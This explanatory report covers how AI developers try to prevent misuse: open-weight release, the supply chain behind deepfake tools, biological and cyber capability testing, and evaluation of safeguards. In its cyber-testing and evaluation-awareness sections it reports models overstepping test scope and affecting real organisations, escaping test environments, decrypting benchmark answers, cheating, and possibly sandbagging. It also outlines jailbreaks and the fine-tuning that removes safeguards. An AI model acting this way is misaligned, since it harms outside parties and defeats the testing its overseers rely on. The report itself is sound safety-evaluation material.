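# Preventing AI misuse before it happens: pre-release testing, guidance for downstream developers and disclosure of AI-generated content

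## Three measures meant to prevent misuse, and who carries them out

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI model to cause harm. People misuse models to write fraudulent messages, break into computer systems and make sexual images of others without their consent. Some countermeasures start only after the harm has happened, such as when a platform deletes an image or the police open a case. The organisation that trains a model can try to prevent misuse earlier by testing the model for it before release, giving guidance and safety tools to the developers who build on it, and making the model's output recognisable as AI-generated.

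The Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation that brings together companies, academics and civil-society groups, considered the three measures together in 2024. On 11 April it held a workshop with GitHub, a site where developers share software code, on foundation models (large models trained on broad data, which others adapt to many tasks), particularly those that anyone can download. *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, by Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, presented the results in July. Part of the motive, according to GitHub's blog post *Advancing responsible practices for open source AI*, published the same day, was that policymakers often understood companies that build and run everything themselves better than they understood models that pass through many hands.

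Srikumar and colleagues sort 15 strategies by when they apply. Preventive strategies are applied before deployment and are meant to make misuse less likely. Detection strategies find misuse once a model is in use, and response strategies deal with the cases found. Ten of the 15 are preventive, and Srikumar and colleagues call three of them key: safety and misuse evaluations, guidance and tools for downstream use, and disclosure of AI-generated content.

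They also assign each strategy to one or more of four actors. A model provider trains and releases a model. A model adapter alters someone else's model for a particular purpose. A hosting service stores models for others to download or runs them on its own machines. An application developer builds a product on top of a model.

| Stage | Strategy | Leading actor | Supporting actor |
|---|---|---|---|
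| Prevent | Source and filter training data responsibly | Provider | Adapter |
| Prevent | Run internal and external safety and misuse evaluations | Provider | Adapter, application developer |
| Prevent | Disclose AI-generated content | Provider, application developer | |
| Prevent | Provide downstream guidance and tools | Provider | Adapter |
| Prevent | Publish a licence that forbids harmful uses | Provider | |
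| Prevent | Moderate hosted models | Hosting service | |
| Prevent | Add safety measures for the specific use | Adapter, application developer | |
| Prevent | Release in stages | Provider | |
| Prevent | Build durable safeguards into the model | Provider | Adapter |
| Prevent | Release models with digital signatures or "fingerprints" | Provider | |
| Detect | Monitor misuse, unintended use and user feedback | Provider, application developer | Adapter, hosting service |
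| Detect | Open channels for reporting incidents | Provider, hosting service, application developer | Adapter |
| Respond | Penalise breaches of policy | Hosting service, application developer | |
| Respond | Plan for incidents and for withdrawing a model | Provider, hosting service | Adapter |
| Respond | Publish transparency reports | Provider, hosting service, application developer | |

The provider has a leading role in 12 of the 15 strategies, including all three key preventive ones. The workshop's summary chart presents the leading roles as an initial consensus and the supporting roles only as worth exploring. This is a lot of responsibility for one actor, and the provider of a downloadable model has no control over much of what happens after people download it.

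### Open weights and access through a service

Some providers keep a model on their own servers. People use it through a web page or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests and receive answers. The provider can monitor requests, block some of them and shut out customers who break the rules. Other providers release open-weight models, which means they publish the model's weights, the numerical values learned in training that determine its behaviour. Anyone can then download, run and modify the model.

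*Background*, a chapter on model weights from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), describes what changes once weights are public. People can fine-tune the model, or train it further on their own examples, at far less cost than training a new one. A hospital might do this to adapt a model to its records, but a malicious user can do it to remove the safeguards and then share the altered model. The provider cannot recall the weights, even if every major website removes them, because people who already have copies can share them directly. The French company Mistral AI, for example, released its model Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls. And since users can run the model on their own hardware, the provider never sees their requests. This helps a bank or clinic keep its data confidential, but it also hides misuse.

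The difference between open-weight and service-only models is one of degree, because users also get round the safeguards of service-only models, either by "jailbreaking" them (wording a request so that the model answers what it should refuse) or by fine-tuning them through the API where the provider allows it. Some open-weight models are also easier to police than others. NTIA notes that large or heavily used models tend to run in commercial data centres, where legal takedown requests can be more effective than they are against a small model on a laptop. A provider can also begin with restricted access and publish the weights later if the early period turns up nothing alarming, but it cannot reverse that release. The Partnership on AI warns providers in *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* that they will in effect be unable to shut down the systems that others have built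 on released weights.

### The chain of actors: the case of intimate images

Srikumar and colleagues illustrate the division of labour with the example of non-consensual intimate images, which are realistic nude or sexual pictures of a real person made or shared without that person's agreement. Evidence gathered since 2024 lets us check how well each party has done its part.

First, the model provider can screen harmful material out of the training data and keep pictures of children apart from adult sexual content, so that the model is less able to combine them. It can also add filters that block such images. EU law has required safeguards of this kind since 2 December 2026. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release, providers may not put a system that makes these images on the EU market unless it has adequate technical safeguards against them. *EU ban on AI nudification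 apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reports a maximum fine of €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. However, users who download a model can turn its filters off.

The adapter comes next, and Srikumar and colleagues ask adapters to add content filters. Many have instead adapted models to generate images of real people. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) studied adapted image models on two hosting services, Civitai and Hugging Face, up to December 2024. On Civitai they found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity", with almost 15 million downloads between them. Nearly all seemed to be meant for making photorealistic pictures of a named person. Four in five used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original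 weights frozen and trains only small added matrices. According to online tutorials, making such a model takes about 20 photographs of the person, a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory and as little as 15 minutes. At least one of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

These figures count tools, and nobody knows how many images people made with them. For ethical reasons, the researchers generated no images themselves and worked from the models' names, tags and descriptions. They also can't say what share of the models had a sexual purpose. Uploaders had tagged 14.5% of the celebrity models "sexy" but only 0.2% "nude", and a ban on sexual depictions of real people gives uploaders a reason to hide a sexual purpose. Of roughly 2,080 deepfake models that the researchers labelled by hand, 96% depicted women.

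Hosting services can refuse or remove such models. Hugging Face's rules already prohibited content published without the consent of the people it represents, yet Hawkins and colleagues found almost 200 deepfake models there. They found nearly 1,900 on Civitai, though that sample, unlike the Hugging Face one, held only LoRA models. Civitai's policy at the time banned suggestive pictures of real people on the site itself but did not expressly ban models for making them, so an uploader could advertise such a model with a modest portrait. Civitai did enforce a firm rule against models optimised for child sexual abuse material. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload them, and the researchers found no models designed to produce photorealistic images of minors, though their search of names and tags could have missed a disguised one. The contrast still suggests that a hosting service could do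 more against deepfake models than Civitai was doing.

The application developer can build in detection and give users a way to report abuse. Access through a service ought to help most here, because one company often trains the model, runs the application and sees every request, but this does not guarantee that the company will act. In June 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026), an investigation found sexualised deepfakes of famous women still on the platform of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Other application developers sell the abuse as their product. "Nudification" sites turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude, and NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ apps but still online* (2026) reported that EU users could still reach nine of the ten most popular ones the day after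 the ban took effect. One day is too short to judge enforcement, but the finding does show that the operators of those nine had not withdrawn in advance.

Social media platforms can act when someone tries to spread the image. The British regulator Ofcom (2026) gave them until 30 September 2026 to adopt hash matching or prove that they curb such images by equally effective means. Firms that fail in their duties face fines of up to 10% of global revenue. Hash matching turns a known image into a digital fingerprint and compares new uploads against a list of fingerprints. With StopNCII, the tool that Ofcom recommends, a victim can create the fingerprint on her own device without sharing the picture. She needs a copy of the picture to do this, however, and hash matching misses newly generated fakes because their fingerprints are not yet on the list.

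The last actor is the user, who writes the request. Users can report what they see, and the EU ban also covers deployers, the organisations and professionals that use an AI system under their own authority. But in this example, the user is often the person the other five actors are trying to stop.

### Misuse, reckless use and the reach of each measure

Some people do harm with a model without meaning to. In a filing to the US government that Srikumar and colleagues draw on, GitHub (2024) divided the risks of AI systems into malicious use and reckless use. It listed deception, hacking, terrorism and harassment as malicious use. Reckless use covers cases where someone trusted an untrustworthy system: a company deploys a model in a setting it is unfit for, a biased model feeds into decisions about people, or an attacker exploits a weakness that the developer never looked for.

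GitHub argued that in the reckless cases, open weights add no risk compared with models behind an API and may reduce it, because published code and documentation help developers choose and build well. It conceded that open weights add some risk of malicious use, because a person whom a commercial service would block or detect can instead download a model that has no filters or monitoring. GitHub, which has a stake in the matter as a host of open-source projects, held that the evidence in early 2024 did not justify government restrictions on open release. Its distinction between reckless and malicious use is useful even if one rejects that conclusion. Srikumar and colleagues adopt the distinction and add that deliberate misuse may call for public-safety measures outside the model, such as security protocols in biological laboratories.

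A single incident can involve both recklessness and misuse. Suppose a small company releases a photo-editing app and never considers that someone might use it to make a fake nude of a classmate. The company was reckless, and the teenager who uploads the classmate's picture commits misuse. The three preventive measures have the most to offer in mixed cases like this, and each influences a different person.

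Before release, testers can tell the provider what the model could help someone do and whether its refusals and filters hold. If the model readily turns photographs of people into nude images, the provider can retrain it, add a filter, restrict access or hold the weights back. Testing doesn't block misuse by itself, so its value depends on what the provider does with the results.

Guidance works only on developers who are willing to follow it, so it won't stop the operator of a nudification site. The photo-editing company, however, might read the provider's documentation, learn of the risk and install a ready-made filter. Srikumar and colleagues cite Llama Guard, a model that Meta published to help developers screen the inputs and outputs of their applications.

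Disclosure is meant to prevent misuse by telling people that AI generated what they see or hear. A provider can embed a hidden signal in an image, and EU law now requires a machine-readable mark. An application can add a visible notice. If the harm comes from deception, as with a cloned voice asking for money, a warning that the listener notices could prevent it. But a fake nude humiliates its subject even when every viewer knows it is fake, so the signal can at best help investigators trace the system that made it.

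Srikumar and colleagues drew their list from expert discussion, without measuring how much misuse each strategy prevents, and they expect the strategies to differ widely in effect. They think licences that forbid harmful uses may achieve little, because enforcement is difficult once a model circulates freely. Outside evaluations depend on a pool of skilled evaluators that was still forming in 2024, and even an expensive round of tests may miss the misuse that later occurs. A watermark has to survive cropping, compression and editing, and anyone who runs an open text model can leave out the step that adds it.

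Other difficulties are matters of judgement. Someone has to decide which requests a model should refuse, and a provider's choice carries over to every application built on the model, including ones the provider never imagined. The authors also ask that the benefits of open models be considered, because these models may strengthen defences against misuse, in some areas by enough to outweigh the added risk. They could not say when the risks would be high enough to argue against release, and reported that as of July 2024 nobody had yet articulated the risk thresholds that might weigh against publishing a model's weights.

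## How developers test what a model could help someone do

To decide whether a model is safe to release, a developer has to know how it could help someone cause harm. A capability evaluation tests what help the model could give without safeguards, so testers often use a version that has none. They check separately whether the finished product's refusals and filters work.

Developers usually publish the results in a system card, a report on a model's tests, limits and safeguards. Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, published one for Claude Mythos 5 in June (Anthropic, 2026) and another for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026). Both cards explain the tests for biological and chemical weapons in enough detail for a reader to follow the reasoning. Each model also has a "Fable" version for the general public, which is the same model with stricter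 safeguards.

### From a threat model to a threshold

An evaluation begins with a threat model, which describes who might misuse the model, what harm they intend and how the model could help them. A novice who wants to copy a known weapon needs explanations and troubleshooting, while a state laboratory already has trained staff and might want expertise they lack. Anthropic had such laboratories in mind when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. It cited a US intelligence assessment that several states probably run offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes, and warned that skilled attackers can make dangerous work look like ordinary research. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, the company has blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support weapons development. This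 doesn't prove that they wanted a weapon, but it is some evidence that trained users could be a risk.

Next, testers ask what stops most would-be attackers. A model adds little by repeating a fact that anyone can find in a library. Making a biological weapon takes knowledge and practical skill over many steps, each of which can fail, so Anthropic studies whether a model can help someone through the whole sequence, not whether it answers a single dangerous question. For fraud, the obstacle is labour. Almost anyone can write a begging message, but keeping up believable conversations with a thousand victims takes a large staff. A fraud test should therefore measure how much labour the model saves as well as how convincing its messages are.

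Testers can't ask people to make a pathogen or steal from pensioners, so they use proxy tasks, which are safe tasks that require similar skills. In one of Anthropic's proxies, the model predicts which altered versions of a harmless virus used in gene therapy will assemble correctly. In another, teams plan how to protect crops against an imaginary engineered disease. Anthropic describes success at the virus task as necessary but not sufficient for the more dangerous work.

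A model may give a skilled user good answers even if it answers careless questions badly, so testers try to draw out its best performance, a process called elicitation. They remove the model's tendency to refuse, connect it to web search and other tools, give it time and run each task repeatedly. For its expert exercises, Anthropic mostly used an earlier "helpful-only" version with the safeguards against harmful requests removed.

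A task from Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, shows the effect of elicitation. The model receives measurements of some RNA sequences and must predict the scores of others and design new ones that score highly. Anthropic gave each model eight attempts, each with a graphics processor, two hours of tool use and a million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). It then tried a set-up with 24 hours, two million tokens and eight graded reports from an earlier model's attempts. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure, so its standard scores had understated what it could do with more help.

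Testers also need a baseline. Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with the resources they already have, so the result depends on which resources are counted. If the baseline includes rival AI models, each new model may seem to add very little even while AI models together make the task much easier. OpenAI addressed this in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework by measuring help with biological and chemical threats against the tools available in 2021. For the RNA task, Anthropic's baseline is the results of 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology, whom Dyno had tested since 2018.

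Finally, the developer compares the evidence with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, that triggers stronger safeguards or limits on release. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons:

- **CB-1** concerns known weapons. A model reaches it if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage.
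- **CB-2** concerns novel weapons. A model reaches it if it could stand in for the scarce experts whose absence is now the main barrier to developing them. A well-funded team could then do with the model what would otherwise require one of a few world-leading specialists.

OpenAI's 2025 framework sets similar thresholds. A model has "High" capability if it gives novices meaningful help in making known biological or chemical threats, and "Critical" capability if, among other things, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" and adds alert thresholds below them, so that tests can give warning before a model reaches a critical level. OpenAI and Anthropic have both acted without proof that a model had reached a threshold. OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High in July 2025 as a precaution, and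 Anthropic applies CB-1 safeguards to the Mythos models while conceding that it is hard to be fully confident the models pass the CB-1 threshold.

### Question sets and expert red teams

Automated tests are the easiest to repeat from one model to the next. One, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), consists of multiple-choice questions with images. Two longer tasks require the model to plan a complex virology process from end to end. A fourth test checks whether the model can design DNA fragments that would get past screening by companies that sell synthetic DNA and still work as intended. These four tests are relevant to CB-1, and Dyno's tasks are relevant to CB-2.

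| Test | Anthropic's benchmark for notable ability | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1 | Above 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Long virology task 2 | Above 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| VCT, updated version | Expert average of 0.221 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| DNA screening, pathogens passed | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| RNA design, best sequence | Above 75th percentile of people | Met | Met |
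| RNA prediction, all sequences | Above 75th percentile of people | Met, also above 90th | Met, also above 90th |

The newer model, Mythos 5, isn't better at everything, and some of the differences in scores reflect the design of the tests more than the danger. It missed the benchmark on the first virology task partly because its shorter answers left out small steps that earn points under the grading scheme. Anthropic did not regard this as a real loss of ability. The VCT scores are more than double the expert average, but a multiple-choice test can't show whether someone using the model could carry out a laboratory procedure or notice that it had gone wrong.

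Red teaming, in which people or programs play the attacker, fills some of this gap. Anthropic asks specialists in biological and chemical defence to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model's help and then rate the result. One scale rates uplift from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search, to 4, for rare insights that few experts could provide. A second scale, from 0 to 3, rates whether the plan would work.

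The biologists gave Mythos 5.1 a median uplift score of 2, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Of the three chemists, two found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while the third found it very weak and gave it 0. With so few chemists, one person's experience or way of asking questions can change the overall result. The experts considered most of the scenarios largely feasible, but they had guided the model themselves, and a less knowledgeable user might not have corrected its mistakes.

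In Anthropic's crop-protection exercise, each team paired a biologist with a doctorate with someone skilled in using language models, and had 16 hours to plan a defence. Some of the biologists specialised in plant disease and others were general microbiologists. If the generalists do as well as the specialists, the model has probably made up for the knowledge they lacked.

With Mythos 5, two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. Anthropic called this the strongest sign of CB-2 ability from any single test. With Mythos 5.1, the two specialist teams scored slightly higher than the three generalist teams. However, the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure, and the graders could not reliably tell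 whose work was whose. Chance could easily explain the change between June and September, because the first exercise had only six teams and the second had five. Neither exercise had a group working without the model, so the estimate of time saved depends on the graders' judgement.

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the blogger Mowshowitz quotes results from the newer system card for Mythos 5.2, a model Anthropic introduced on 9 November in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). This time the scenarios concerned viruses that infect bacteria, and rare-earth elements. In each scenario, at least 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without it, compared with 8.4 days for the submissions made with Claude Opus 5.5, a model released in September. However, no plan had yet scored above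 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

### Trials with people

A controlled trial measures uplift more directly. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the model, give everyone the same task and compare the results. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may differ in skill or motivation from those who don't.

Suppose that 80 people take part in such a trial. Of the 40 with the model, 14 succeed, and of the 40 without it, 8 succeed. The success rates are 35% and 20%, so the people with the model succeeded 1.75 times as often, a difference of 15 percentage points. To see how far chance could have produced this, we calculate the standard error of the difference:

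√(0.35 × 0.65 / 40 + 0.20 × 0.80 / 40) ≈ 0.098

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about −4 to 34 percentage points. The model might therefore have slightly reduced people's chances of success, or it might have enabled about a third of them to succeed when they would otherwise have failed. A headline saying that the model "raises success by 75%" would be accurate about these 80 people but badly misleading about everyone else. The researchers would need about 140 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference as large as the one they observed.

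*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial that Active Site, a research organisation, ran in the summer of 2025 with 153 novices. They worked in a physical laboratory on tasks that together resemble a procedure for producing viruses. One group could use language models and the other had only the internet. About 5.2% of the group with the models completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of the other group, so the trial found no significant benefit on its main measure. The group with the models did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, though this fell just short of statistical significance. A later analysis of the pooled tasks estimated that the models made success 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

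This is useful evidence against the idea that a model that scores well on a virology quiz can turn a novice into a competent laboratory worker. But so few people in either group finished the sequence that the trial can't rule out a substantial effect. The trial also used models from mid-2025. Large trials take months to plan, run and analyse, and developers now release new models faster than that.

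Anthropic ran a smaller trial for Mythos 5. Seven chemists with doctorates used the model to work on a novel chemical agent, and three others had only the internet. They worked alone and on paper, and outside experts graded the results. Anthropic reported significant uplift over the internet-only group and described the overall level as moderate. The participants' proposed paths were plausible but still depended on untested physics and on scaling up production, which the model could not solve for them. Because the comparison group had only three people, the result is better treated as a reason for caution than as a measurement of uplift.

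Anthropic also formed five teams of three, each with a biologist, an expert in operations and an experienced user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift from Mythos 5 at most stages of a catastrophic biological scenario, but reviewers found critical gaps in every plan they tested. The reported uplift is the teams' own impression rather than a comparison with people who lacked the model.

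### Why the CB-2 judgement was uncertain

Anthropic decided in June that Mythos 5 did not reach the CB-2 threshold, but called the judgement much less clear than for earlier models. This is partly because the threshold is defined by whether a model can substitute for scarce experts. Anthropic thought that Mythos 5 could probably speed up well-funded expert teams and materially increase their chances of developing a novel weapon. It still placed the model below the threshold because Mythos 5 was too weak at open-ended invention and at recovering from critical errors to replace most world-class specialists.

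A model could therefore make an attack more likely without reaching CB-2. An argument for this threshold is that a broader one, covering any acceleration, would include a lot of ordinary scientific software. But CB-2 doesn't correspond to how much a model raises the chance of an attack, which is what matters most to potential victims. Anthropic seems to have recognised this, because it restricted access to advanced biology in Fable 5 even though the model had not crossed the threshold. It has also changed the threshold, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated definition for novel weapons among the changes to its policy. Readers therefore need to know which definition was in force to interpret a statement that a model is "below CB-2".

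The automated tests did little to settle whether Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-2. The model did better than most of the human participants in Dyno's RNA task, and on the harmless-virus task it beat a specialised protein model using reasoning alone. The case for placing it below CB-2 depended mainly on weaknesses people noticed while working with it. It rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new, and it tended to converge on the same design however they asked. It built on weak plans instead of challenging them, presented guesses as firm estimates and sometimes misrepresented earlier findings. Someone relying on the model in place of a specialist probably would not catch such errors, though a specialist might.

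The reviewers had mostly used the helpful-only version, and Anthropic suspects that the weaknesses are more pronounced in that version than in the final model. The evidence for placing Mythos 5.1 below the threshold may therefore be partly a result of the process used to make the model testable. Anthropic says it saw similar weaknesses in the final model, and that the difference between the versions modestly reduces its confidence.

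The conclusion still seems reasonable, since several exercises pointed to the same shortcomings and no expert had rated any model at the level of a world-leading specialist. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reached the same conclusion for a model that differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 didn't cross CB-2 either, but complains that Anthropic has never made clear what results would. The objection is fair, because when a threshold depends on an overall impression, outsiders can't check the decision, and a developer under commercial pressure could keep finding reasons why its latest model falls just short.

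### Agents on simulated networks and in simulated campaigns

Many misuse tests now give the model a goal and let it act as an agent, taking a series of actions with software tools and choosing each one based on the result of the last. This suits cybersecurity particularly well because a simulated network can run the same software as a real company's, and the model doesn't need a person to do laboratory work. Testers can also easily check whether the model obtained the protected data.

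Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 could find flaws in software and turn known flaws into working attacks. In a test based on the Firefox browser, the model succeeded fully in 90% of attempts and at least partly in 98.4%. Anthropic judged that the model was approaching the company's second tier for cyber risk, at which a model can conduct whole operations by itself and develop new methods of attack, though it had not yet seen the model develop new methods. As with biology, the company chose stronger safeguards than its formal judgement required.

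Realistic tests can do damage. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models. Mythos 5 had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network, with its cyber safeguards switched off and access to the internet, as was then standard in AISI's cyber tests. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope and its actions affected real people and organisations. AISI has since stopped allowing internet access as standard. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* found that Claude models had also gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during other tests. Anthropic began that investigation after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment and reached Hugging Face's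 systems. Cutting off the internet prevents some of these accidents but also removes resources that a real attacker would have.

Tests of influence operations are safe but much less realistic. Anthropic asks a helpful-only model to plan and run a covert campaign against simulated people. A model at the second of the test's two tiers could run a deceptive campaign from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight, build relationships, and change people's beliefs without their noticing. Mythos 5.1 scored within the range for that tier, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared to have reached its ceiling and nobody knew whether the model would persuade real people.

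That doubt about the test is legitimate, but Anthropic resolved a similar doubt about CB-1 the opposite way. It treated models as having crossed that threshold because it couldn't rule it out, whereas here it declined to say that the model had crossed because it couldn't confirm it. The difference may be defensible, since a weapon capable of mass death justifies more caution than a propaganda campaign. But two developers with identical scores could report opposite conclusions if they placed the burden of proof differently.

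Tests for fraud have the same problem. A simulated victim has no savings to lose and no suspicious relative to ask for advice. Researchers could ask informed volunteers to judge messages or take part in staged conversations, but people who know they are in a study may be more alert than someone answering the phone at home. It is easier to measure how much work a fraudster could hand over to the model, and that may matter more for this kind of crime.

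### What a low score leaves open

When a model succeeds at a test, testers learn that it can do at least that much. They learn less from a failure, because another user might write a better prompt, supply better tools or simply try more often. If a model succeeds at a task 3% of the time, it has a 78% chance of failing all of eight independent attempts (0.97⁸), and the testers may conclude that it can't do the task. An attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success. This comparison assumes that the attacker can recognise a success, which is much easier with a computer break-in than with a biological design that has to be checked in a laboratory.

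This is why testers describe their results as lower bounds. Sometimes they can't establish an upper bound. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper limit on its abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved before, and METR concluded that it would need more hard tasks to find the limit by testing alone. It based its overall judgement partly on trends across models and information from Anthropic. METR was interested in automated research rather than misuse, but a misuse test that a model mostly passes also fails to show the upper limit of its abilities.

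Developers can leave a margin for error by setting an alert level below the real threshold, or by applying the safeguards for a higher level before they are certain the model has reached it, as Anthropic did with biology. However, filters then block more legitimate scientists. More attempts and larger budgets in testing also help, although testing cannot cover every method that users may discover after release.

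Proxy tasks can overstate or understate the risk from a model. Anthropic plans to drop the DNA screening test because it doubts that the scores indicate whether a design would work in biology. The automatic grader may reject some valid approaches, which would make a model look safer than it is, or accept some designs that would fail, which would make it look more dangerous. A narrow test may also miss the risk from a model that makes all kinds of research a little faster, since each improvement looks small on its own. The best response is to use several different kinds of tests and check whether they agree, which is roughly how Anthropic reached its CB-2 decisions. But agreement is less reassuring if the tests share a flaw, such as requiring only written plans.

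A test also becomes less useful once most models score near the top, or well above the human baseline, because it can no longer distinguish a somewhat dangerous model from a very dangerous one. The VCT is approaching this point as a test of CB-1, and the influence test may already have reached it. Harder replacements take time to build, and their answers must be unpublished so that models can't have seen them in training. Dyno's sequences are unpublished for this reason. As automated tests become less useful, developers rely more on panels of experts, whose judgments take longer, cost more and are harder to compare across models.

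The newest difficulty is that a model may recognise when it is being tested. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out which web-research benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers, which would inflate its score. In a test of dangerous abilities, a model that recognised the test could instead lower its score by holding back, which researchers call sandbagging. Testers would then underestimate what the model could do for an attacker who had persuaded it that the work was harmless.

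Models appear to be recognising tests more often. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, reported more signs than before that the model knew it was being evaluated. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points to a similar trend in Anthropic's figures. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states to look for cases where awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. It found them in 43% of the transcripts from its behavioural audit of Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little idea of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

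*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that gave models a task that tempted them to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when told at the start of the prompt that the environment measured the behaviour of agents. The same statement barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice describes the work as tentative, and it concerns cheating, not dangerous knowledge. Still, if one statement about a test can make this much difference, testers can't assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as it does elsewhere.

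Misuse tests can underestimate a model that conceals its ability. To check for this, testers can train a "helpful-only" version that complies with harmful requests, compare its results with those on harmless tasks of similar difficulty, and look for signs of deliberate failure, or sandbagging, in its reasoning. None of these methods is conclusive. Even the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 occasionally refused or underperformed on a small share of the biology tasks, though Anthropic believed this made no significant difference to its conclusions. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no sandbagging, but the model was also among the best it had tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning. The absence of suspicious reasoning is therefore weaker evidence than it would have been for an earlier model.

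## How developers test whether the safeguards hold

A developer can release a model capable of helping people do serious harm if its safeguards keep users from getting that help. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, describes a two-stage decision in which developers first test whether the model crosses a capability threshold. If it does, they add safeguards, test them, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

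Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, shows how much can depend on the second stage. When its classifiers, which are programs that check requests for signs of misuse, detect a cybersecurity request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. Anthropic found that Fable 5 therefore scores about the same as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests. A hacker gains little from the newer model unless they can get past the classifiers and use Mythos 5's cybersecurity abilities.

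Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, remove dangerous material from training data, and use account controls to decide who may use a model. All three have known weaknesses. Jailbreaks can get past a trained refusal, and according to the Frontier Model Forum, fine-tuning on a few dozen harmful examples can undo the refusal training. Filtering training data fails if the user supplies the missing knowledge in the prompt, and it can remove material that helps with vaccine research.

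Most developers therefore combine several safeguards, which they need to test both separately and together. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and a filter also blocks 90%. If the two fail independently, only 1% get past both. If the same ways of disguising a request work against both, as many as 10% get through. Separate tests can show which safeguard is weaker, but only a test of the whole system can show how many harmful requests get past both.

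### The UK institute's procedure

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* divides the work into five steps:

1. State the requirement. A usage policy might forbid customers to carry out cyberattacks with the model. The developer turns this into a claim about the safeguards, namely that they prevent customers from doing so, and adds which attackers it has in mind and what it assumes about them.
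2. Describe the safeguards. System safeguards, such as refusals and filters, stop someone who has access to the model from getting harmful help. Access safeguards keep dangerous users out altogether. Maintenance safeguards keep the other two effective over time. Protection against theft of the model is a separate matter.
3. Gather evidence. Developers can hire red teams, run fixed sets of test requests and use AI to search for weaknesses. Outsiders should collect some of the evidence or check what the developer has collected.
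4. Plan reassessment. Safeguards that work on release day may fail once users invent new jailbreaks, so the developer commits to regular retesting.
5. Judge whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The developer writes a justification, shows it to outside critics and ideally publishes a version without the sensitive details.

The institute published a template of questions for developers alongside the paper, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*. But a developer could answer every question and still not know how strong its safeguards need to be. Almost any safeguard makes attacks harder and no known safeguard prevents all of them, so a useful requirement has to specify something in between.

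The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* suggests a way to set the standard. With Redwood Research, MATS and MIT, the institute wrote an example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In the example, an imaginary developer has a red team estimate how much effort it takes to bypass the safeguards. The developer then combines this estimate with evidence about the model's abilities and likely attackers to estimate the remaining risk.

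This simplified example uses invented numbers. Suppose 200 people a year want to use a model for a serious attack, and its help would raise each person's chance of success by two percentage points. Without safeguards, we would expect four additional successful attacks a year. If a bypass takes 50 hours of skilled work and only 5% of the 200 persist that long, ten people get the model's help and the expected number falls to 0.2 a year, or one every five years.

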